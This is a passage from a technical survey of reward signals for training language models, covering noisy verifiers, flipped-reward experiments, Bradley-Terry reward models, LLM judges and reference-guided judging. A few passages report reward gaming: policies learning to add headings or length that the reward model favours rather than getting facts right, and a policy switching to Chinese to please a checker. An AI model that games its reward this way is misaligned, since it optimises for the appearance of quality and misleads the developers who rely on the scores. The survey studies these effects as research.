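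*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, compares a rule checker with an LLM verifier on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so flexibility alone doesn't make a verifier more accurate.

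A model can also err towards rejecting. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) turned reward models' scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

It is also possible to use the reference answer without checking whether anything matches it. In VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning as usual. The program then puts the reference answer after that reasoning and computes how probable the policy finds it. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning, and a₁, …, aₙ the tokens of the reference answer, the reward is

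R = π(a₁ | x, z) · π(a₂ | x, z, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | x, z, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

VeriFree's score is closely related to an exact-match check. Suppose the reference answer is "1989" and, after a given piece of reasoning, the policy would write it 70% of the time. An exact-match check returns 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. VeriFree gives the reasoning 0.7 directly, so the average is the same but the score doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample.

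The product gets very small for long references. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.12, and if the policy would have chosen a synonym for one of them, so that its probability is 0.01, the reward drops to about 0.001. *RLPR* (2025) therefore uses the mean of the token probabilities:

R = (1/n) · [π(a₁ | x, z) + … + π(aₙ | x, z, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

The same two references now get 0.90 and 0.86. But averaging, like BLEU, can give a high score even when the policy gets the key word wrong. Suppose the reference is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", each word is a token, and the policy's reasoning has led it to 1991. It may still give the first five words a probability of 0.9 each and 1989 only 0.05. The mean is then 0.76, compared with 0.90 if the reasoning had led to the right year. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.03 and 0.53, a much larger gap. Using only "1989"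 as the reference avoids the problem.

Both methods reward reasoning that makes the key's wording more likely under the policy. VeriFree gives a high reward only when the whole wording is likely, while RLPR needs only most of it to be. If the key is "1/2" but the policy is more likely to write "0.5", the reward is low even though the policy has the right value. In VeriFree's experiments, adding equivalent answers to the key helped only slightly. On general questions, though, RLPR's reward scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one, according to the figures in Gupta and Joshi.

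### Why random errors mostly slow learning

How much harm a checker's errors do depends on whether they are random. Suppose that they depend only on whether the response is correct, and not on its wording or on the question. Let FP be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response and FN the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

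J = 1 − FP − FN

A GRPO update depends only on differences in reward within a group of answers. With a perfect checker, a correct answer scores 1 point more than an incorrect one. Random errors shrink the average difference to J, which is 1 minus the checker's false positive and false negative rates. J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for Cai and colleagues' rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for their LLM verifier. The LLM verifier's signal is therefore about half as strong as a perfect checker's, but correct answers still score higher on average.

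GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which errors change as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one is J/σ. Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q is the share of all responses that the checker accepts. For the two MATH-500 verifiers this gives:

| | Perfect checker | Rule checker | LLM verifier |
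|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Advantage gap when half the responses are correct | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| Advantage gap when 90% are correct | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

Checker errors do more harm as the policy improves. When nearly every response is correct, a perfect checker gives almost all ones, so σ is small. An unreliable checker still gives a mixture of ones and zeros, which keeps σ large and the gap small.

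From this gap Rad and colleagues derived how p, the probability of a wrong response, changes over training:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero. At J = 0 nothing moves except by chance, and below zero the policy gets steadily worse. They summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

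That slogan understates the delay. By their own analysis, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect checker, but only to 1/t if the checker rejects any correct responses at random. Late in training, reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 would take 10 times as many steps with the perfect checker and 100 times as many with the imperfect one.

The formula also helps explain why false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives in their experiments on Python tasks. With J set to 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when the errors were mostly false positives and 16.0% when they were mostly false negatives, against 20.8% without errors. The two runs had the same J but different values of σ. For example, if 10% of responses are correct, a checker with a 60% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate accepts 63% of responses, and the advantage gap is 0.62. With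 the two rates swapped, it accepts 13% and the gap is 0.89. False positives therefore do more harm on hard tasks, where most responses are wrong.

J is more useful than precision for comparing checkers, because precision depends on how often the policy is right. Cai and colleagues' LLM verifier would have a precision of 71% on a policy that is right half the time and 22% on one that is right a tenth of the time, but its J would be the same on both. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. Yan and colleagues' test has equal numbers of each, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy gives a J of 0.92 with the reference answer and 0.58 without it.

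A designer who knows FP and FN can replace each reward r with (r − FP)/J, which on average equals the true reward. In GRPO, this correction has no effect if the program applies it before computing advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. Cai and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore apply their corrections afterwards. Dividing by J also multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is about four for the LLM verifier. Cai and colleagues also offer a correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which a small model can estimate during training by rechecking about a tenth of the rule's rejections. With real verifiers, this correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule.

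### Training with flipped rewards

Lv and colleagues corrupted a working checker to test how well training works despite errors. They flipped every reward for a randomly chosen share of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. Flipping with probability f makes both error rates equal to f, so J = 1 − 2f. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J = 0, training failed, as the theory predicts.

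But Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 at that noise level, so the theory predicts slower learning, not a collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before reinforcement learning.

Another of their runs, which rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking answers, suggests why Qwen did so well. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses grew too long for the length limit, so most of the rise from 5% evidently required no information about which answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from rewards for correct answers, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had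 seen the test problems in training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 72.02% is therefore weak evidence that a policy can learn something new from a checker that is wrong 40% of the time.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit whole questions or single responses. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected errors on individual responses to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping all eight leaves the rewards equal,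 and the group has no effect. Flipping one gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65 and the others 0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

More computation doesn't always make up for the errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics with injected errors and increased the number of responses per prompt, but the gap in accuracy persisted. "Rate, not fate" concerns more training steps, so this experiment doesn't quite test it. In theory, however, a KL penalty can also make the gap permanent, because the point where the penalty balances the reward depends on J.

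Real checkers also repeat their mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak set of code tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out the way random errors do. A rule that rejects 12/36 when the key has 1/3 is just as consistent. This can be fairly harmless, because the policy can learn to reduce its fractions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. The outcome was worse in Yan and colleagues' training runs, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy below its starting point. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62, so random errors at that rate should only have slowed the policy's learning.

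### What the check leaves out

Even a checker with J = 1 measures only whether the final answer matches the key, so clarity and tone have no direct effect on training, as in the Berlin Wall example. It also gives no credit for partial success. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object that all-or-nothing checkers give too little credit to partly correct answers, and add a reward model's score to make finer distinctions.

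The check also doesn't examine how the policy got its answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. *Cliff* (2026) had a second language model, the teacher, judge the reasoning in mathematics responses during training. The teacher agreed with the final-answer check on 85% to 90% of responses. In some of the others, the check accepted the answer but the teacher rejected the reasoning. Some of these disagreements are probably the teacher's mistakes, since a weaker teacher agreed with the check less often.

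Finally, the check scores responses against the key even when the key is wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* observes that the effect of a wrong key depends on whether the policy ever produces the same wrong answer. If a typing error turns 1989 into 9189, no response matches, all four rewards are 0, and the prompt is wasted. If the key is 1991, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0. The wrong answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each correct answer gets −0.58, when the signs should be reversed.

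Zhu and Kang tested the harmful case in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), using a model's own wrong answers as the key. By Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be wrong. The correction based on the false-negative rate failed even with the true error rates, because it assumes random errors. Only rechecking the keys helped. Of the answers chosen as errors, 16.4% were actually correct but had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

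## Training a reward model on human comparisons

Responses to requests for a poem or job advice can't be graded against an answer key, and people who rate them from 1 to 10 tend to use the scale differently. Asking people which of two responses they prefer is easier. A reward model learns from many of these choices to assign a score to a single response.

### From choices to a score

Developers build a reward model in three steps:

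1. Collect preference pairs. A labeller reads a prompt with two or more responses and picks the better one, or ranks them all.
2. Replace a language model's output layer. The usual layer turns the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every possible next token. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number.
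3. Train the model on the pairs, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

Many papers call the result a scalar reward model, after its single output, though *RRC* (2026) and others call it discriminative. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ of the difference is the probability that a person prefers y₊, so a low loss means that the model finds the recorded choices probable.

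Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The model then gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 minus the probability of the labeller's choice, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores closely, including those where the labeller made a mistake.

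When labellers disagree about a pair of responses, the average loss is lowest at a particular gap between the two scores. If 82% of them prefer the first response, that gap is about 1.5. If they all prefer it, widening the gap always lowers the loss. A large gap therefore means that labellers chose one response consistently, which they may do even when it is only slightly better.

InstructGPT's reward model started from GPT-3 after the imitation stage. Each ranking of four to nine responses gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step, which also saved computation because the model reads each response only once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that training a reward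 model as large as the largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, could be unstable, so the team used one with 6 billion.

### Why scores don't compare across prompts

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every response to a prompt about the Berlin Wall, while leaving all other scores alone, would not change the loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that comparisons therefore identify the true reward only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

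A poem with a score of 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a history answer with a score of 2. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the score offsets between prompts are unlikely to be random, but the loss does not align them. A developer who keeps every response in a dataset above some threshold may mostly be selecting prompts whose responses tend to score high, rather than the better responses to each prompt.

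Applying σ to a single score does not give the probability that the response is good. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried this with a leading scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on questions with known answers. The resulting probabilities averaged 0.90, but 47% of the responses were correct.

The shift does no harm in reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the training objective is

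π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.

Multiplying every score by the same number, however, can change the best policy. Suppose the starting policy writes only two responses, equally often, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5. With β = 1, the best policy writes the first one 82% of the time. Doubling both scores raises this to 95%, exactly as halving β would, even though the ranking of the responses stays the same. A developer who swaps one reward model for another and keeps the old β may therefore change how strongly the penalty restrains the policy without noticing.

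Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies, because the spacing of the scores also matters. If one model gives three responses 2.0, 1.9 and 0 and the other gives them 2.0, 0.1 and 0, the first gives the middle response a much higher reward. A benchmark that counts correct choices would rate the two models equally, and best-of-n would select the same response with either, since both use only the ranking.

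In GRPO, the overall scale of the rewards has no effect if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages the same. But the division also magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 0 and 1, even though gaps of a hundredth of a point may well be noise. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so β must again suit the scale of the rewards.

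### How well a model can predict the labels

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second set of labellers, whose choices the team didn't use for training, agreed on 77.3%. To test whether a reward model can predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on, the team divided its labellers into five groups, trained models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on those of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% by those in the held-out group.

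A reward model can match human labels more often than labellers match each other, so a model with 72.4% accuracy may still have room to improve even if labellers agree only 72.6% of the time. Suppose that on every pair, each labeller independently has an 84% chance of picking the more popular response. Two labellers then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), while a perfect model would match 84% of the labels. If instead people were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the same agreement rate would limit a perfect model to 73%. The published figures aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, so the model may have been almost perfect or more than ten points short.

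Agreement can be much lower. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites about 63% for a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper in which labellers chose the best of four continuations, had already reported low agreement and noted that similar outputs often have no clear winner. During training, a reward model has to distinguish between responses from the same policy, which tend to be similar.

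Some disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a blunt answer to a gentler one, and 40% find the blunt answer deeply insulting. The comparisons record only the 60-40 split, so the loss is lowest when the blunt answer scores 0.4 points higher, even if the gentler answer would leave people better off overall. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, when such hidden differences affect the labels, the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of how strongly people prefer it.

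Their own remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each response. They keep a language model fixed and attach a small diffusion network, which turns random noise into a score. Running the network repeatedly on the same response gives many scores, which may cluster in two places if people are divided. A developer can then use the average as an ordinary reward, or a low percentile to avoid responses that some people would strongly dislike. On data that several people had labelled, the scores clustered more as the labellers disagreed more.

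### What the loss can learn

The loss measures how well the reward model predicts the labels, not how good the responses are. The model can therefore lower its loss by using any feature of a response that helps predict the label, whether or not that feature had anything to do with the labeller's choice.

If labellers always choose the more accurate response, and that response is also the one with headings in 80% of pairs, a reward model that can't check facts can still learn to favour headings. Scoring responses with headings 1.39 points higher reduces its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50. Headings wouldn't help a model that judged accuracy perfectly, but real models judge it imperfectly, so they can reduce their loss by using both. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because headings predict the label just as well in a million pairs as in a thousand. Length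 is the best-known feature of this type.

Such a model is right on 80% of ordinary pairs. But a policy trained on its scores may learn to add headings rather than get facts right, because adding headings is much easier. The 2019 paper warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that asking the same labellers to evaluate the result would not show whether their judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

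Developers may also deliberately ask for labels that differ from what they want. When InstructGPT's labellers compared responses for training, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those mattered most to it. The reward model could not learn the evaluation priorities from the training labels.

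### Judges that write before they score

A scalar reward model computes its score in one pass through the text, so it cannot redo a step or write down an intermediate result, even when the response is a two-page derivation. An LLM judge keeps its ordinary output layer and writes out its reasoning, followed by a verdict that a program can extract. Papers also call such judges generative reward models.

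Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) describe a typical design in *MR3*. The judge receives a task, one or more responses and a rubric, and writes a reasoning trace, a short explanation and a score. Depending on the instructions, it can grade a single response, compare two, or answer yes or no. To train the judge, they collected judgements from a larger model, kept those that matched known labels, and taught a smaller model to imitate 100,000 of them. A developer can also prompt an existing model instead of training one.

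A judge that compares responses doesn't directly give each one a reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) had the judge score both responses in a pair from 0 to 10, repeated this with the order reversed, and averaged each response's scores over all its comparisons. A group of eight responses needs 56 judgements, each with its own written reasoning, whereas a scalar model needs eight passes and generates no text. Comparing the other seven responses with one chosen at random reduces the number of judgements to 14.

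### Training with a scalar model and with a judge

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the extra work pays off. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 real user prompts with no reference answers, using either of two scalar models or a judge. The judge was Qwen3-8B itself, with a prompt and no further training, and it compared responses in pairs. Other language models then judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two collections of general requests. The numbers are win rates in percent against a fixed set of responses, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length:

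| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Scalar: Athene-RM-8B | 70.9 | 25.4 | 57.9 |
| Scalar: Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Judge: Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 32.7 | 61.9 |

The judge clearly leads on the hard prompts, where the uncertainty is about ±1.6 points. On AlpacaEval, it leads the better scalar model by a negligible half point.

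Much of the judge's advantage seems to come from comparing responses. In a similar experiment with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge, pairwise comparison raised the hard-prompt score from 6.4 to 8.5, and comparing three responses at a time raised it to 10.1. When the judge graded each response separately, as a scalar model does, the score fell to 5.3, below the 6.0 of the policy trained with Skywork's scalar model. That judge still wrote out its reasoning, so reasoning alone didn't improve the score on these prompts.

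There are two other reasons for caution. First, the benchmarks also use LLM judges, which may favor the same kinds of outputs as the judge used in training. Second, the Skywork model is built on Llama, while the policy and its judge are both Qwen3. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so some of the gap may be due to this mismatch rather than to scalar scores.

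The case for judges is stronger in mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems without giving any reward model the answers, then measured its accuracy on five sets of competition problems. The starting policy averaged 35.2%. The best of three scalar models raised this to only 36.1%, even though one of the three was made for mathematics, and Athene lowered it to 29.8%. The judges in this experiment graded responses one at a time. Accuracy rose to 38.8% when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own work and to 41.9% when Qwen3-32B was the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge it reached only 35.7%, slightly below the best scalar model, so a judge has to be good at the task for its reasoning to be worth the extra computation.

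### Judges that return a probability

Agnihotri and Kapoor wanted a judge that returns a usable probability without generating text. They used a language model with 26 billion parameters and an output layer that chooses among named options. For each response, they asked the model whether the final answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "correct". They did not give the model the answer key.

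Two corrections follow. The model may favour whichever option comes first, so they ask the question in both orders and average the results. They then adjust the average, p, with a formula called Platt scaling:

reward = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

Fitting a and b on 1,024 labelled responses from other models gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 71% of responses with a reward of 0.71 should be correct. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, calibrated rewards can be compared across prompts.

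They trained Qwen3-1.7B with different rewards on 5,584 mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500:

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

As a reward, the calibrated judge matched the answer key, and the result with the random reward shows that training alone explains little of the gain. The comparison with the ordinary judge is less decisive. That judge got the same corrections but used the model's normal output layer. On the policy's own responses, the calibrated judge's probabilities were off by 0.07 on average and the ordinary judge's by 0.14, but the 1.3-point difference between the policies trained with them is within the noise. In 57% of the groups, the eight responses were either all right or all wrong, so better judgements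 could make little difference.

Training with this method gave lower accuracy than training with the answer key when the problems were harder. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, and added some credit to the reward for correct steps before the first error. After 50 training steps, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, against 75.3% with the answer key. The difference isn't statistically significant, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower. The judge had become overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the responses were correct. Correct responses received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. The judge had been calibrated on responses to problems of mixed difficulty, and the calibration didn't carry over to problems that the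 policy nearly always fails.

These findings come from a single run per reward, with one small policy and only mathematics. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and there was no training run with a scalar model for comparison.

### Current rankings and which to choose

Scalar models lead several of the main rankings. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of responses with subtle differences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M ranks first with 96.0% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B second with 92.8%, according to figures that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces from Skywork's own report. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the second-ranked model as the best public one on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. RewardBench 2 is harder than choosing from a pair because the right response has to score higher than three wrong ones in most categories, according to Ai2, the institute that runs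 it.

The Skywork models use a standard architecture, and their success seems to come mostly from their training data. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes them as simple Bradley-Terry models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs. People checked some of the labels, and language models used those to curate the rest.

They aren't ahead on everything. On JudgeBench, which pairs a correct response with a wrong one, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured 78.0% for their calibrated model and 74.4% for Skywork's second-placed model. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) ranks scalar models highest overall but finds that most score only around 70% on mathematical reasoning, where judges do better. High rank also doesn't reliably predict training results. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, training with the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 raised the average mathematics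 score by less than a point.

A scalar model makes sense when the goal is general human preference, a strong model exists in the policy's own family, and there are many responses to score. It is also the natural way to use a company's own large collection of comparisons. Even a judge that writes nothing is slow if it is large. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, scoring 256 responses took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step, and they estimate that a judge writing several critiques per response would have to generate 10 to 100 times as much text.

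A judge that writes out its assessment is worth using when quality depends on reasoning and a model much better than the policy is available. It also suits developers whose criteria change often, since rewriting a prompt is easier than collecting new labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a judge guided by rubrics, and that Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks responses in a tournament. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar scoring and written judging in one model.

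Whichever kind a developer trains, the training responses should include some from the policy itself. The InstructGPT team could collect new comparisons from its latest policy and train a new reward model on them. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to judge responses written by the policy, the policy scored 43.4% in mathematics, compared with 41.9% with the untrained judge. Training the judge on responses from a weaker or a stronger model made it more accurate on those responses, but the policy then scored only 41.1% and 40.4%, respectively.

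## Showing a learned judge the reference

A judge that sees only a prompt and a response has to supply the right answer from its own knowledge. A reference answer can provide what the judge doesn't know, and Yan and colleagues found that it helps a lot on reasoning questions. When the prompt asks for advice or a summary, the reference is only one of many good responses, so it is less obvious how the judge should use it.

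Developers have tried at least four ways to use the reference: putting it in the judge's prompt, training a reward model to compare responses with it, treating it as a baseline to beat, and having a language model turn it into a rubric.

### Putting the reference in the judge's prompt

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much a reference helps on general requests. They took 1,385 pairs of responses that people had already compared, from five datasets, and asked 11 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to pick the better response in each pair. Every judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the judges, wrote the references. Averaged over judges and datasets, agreement with the human choice was:

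| Prompt | Reference shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, from earlier work | No | 72.3% |
| The team's own prompt | No | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt with little guidance on using the reference | Yes | 74.0% |
| "Pick the closer match" | Yes | 77.7% |
| "Judge quality with the reference's help" | Yes | 79.1% |

Adding the reference without explaining how to use it gained less than two points over the plain comparison. The best prompt gained 6.8 points over the plain comparison, which is the paper's headline figure, and 5.4 points over the team's own prompt without a reference. The best prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge should check each response's facts against it, especially numbers, work out how the reference satisfies the request, and then see how closely each response does the same. The judge still ends by choosing the response that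 follows the instruction better.

The closer-match prompt instead has the judge pick the response more similar to the reference. It also tells the judge to ignore shared words and formatting if the response doesn't do what the user asked, so it is very different from measuring word overlap, as BLEU does. With weak judges it did almost as well as the other prompt. But GPT-4o, using references it had written itself, agreed with people 87.6% of the time when judging quality and 84.6% when picking the closer match, compared with 86.8% when it had no reference. One likely explanation is that similarity to a strong model's answer is a better guide than a weak judge's own opinion, while a strong judge becomes less accurate when it sets its opinion aside.

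The results for single judges fit this. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6% with the reference, but Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one of the 11 judges got slightly worse. The gain was also larger than average, at about seven points, on a dataset of deliberately misleading pairs, in which the worse response has an engaging tone or neat formatting but doesn't follow the instruction.

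GRPO needs a score for each response, not a choice between two. When the judges graded each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and the response with the higher grade counted as the winner, accuracy was 67.8% without a reference and 73.6% with one. The reference helped here too, but separate grades were less accurate than direct comparisons.

Mediocre references did surprisingly little harm. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, accuracy on four of the datasets was 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter model, 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, an older and much smaller model, and 83.2% with no reference. (The paper's text gives 80.3% for that last figure, which seems to be the result for a single dataset.) The evidence that better references help strong judges is weaker. Human editing raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 86.8%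 to 88.4%, but the editor revised only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong, so the edits could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

#### Training with the reference-guided judge

Another way to use references is to train the policy to imitate them, which worked at least as well as a BLEU reward in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues therefore used references for both imitation and judging. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, for about $40, and two small models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new responses to every prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The best and worst of the five became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without computing a reward during training.

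The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval (with the correction for length) and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with itself as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
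| Imitation, then DPO with itself as judge, reference shown | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation and self-judging, neither of which requires showing the judge a reference. Showing it one adds 2.3 to 5.6 points. On AlpacaEval the gain is well outside the margin of error, which is under a point, but the 2.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is not. Adding the reference was enough to match ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, without using any preference labels. The references were clearly still useful after imitation, and much more so when given to the judge than when used to compute ROUGE. The benefit was largest on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks it was smaller for the Qwen model, though still considerable for Llama.

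Repeating the Llama run with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the final AlpacaEval score from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of the drop occurred during imitation, after which the score was only 28.7. Showing the judge these weaker references still added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, but the Arena-Hard gain is so unlike the other results that I would not rely on it.

### Training a model to compare with a reference

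An ordinary reward model can't make good use of a reference. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding one to the prompt lowered two such models' agreement with people, from 72.4% to 70.6% for one and from 66.7% to 64.5% for the other. This isn't surprising, since both had learned to score responses without a reference.

The team's alternative, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), takes the prompt, a reference and a response as input, and puts out one number. It learns in two stages. The first needs no human labels. A program picks two language models at random from a pool of 184, including many intermediate versions of one model. The first model writes two continuations of a piece of text x, called a₁ and a₂, and the second model writes one, called b. The loss is

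loss = −log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

where the first text after x serves as the reference. This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the "preferred" response is now the one from the same source as the reference. In the second stage, people rank three responses to a prompt from best to worst, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁, y₂) − r(x, y₁, y₃))

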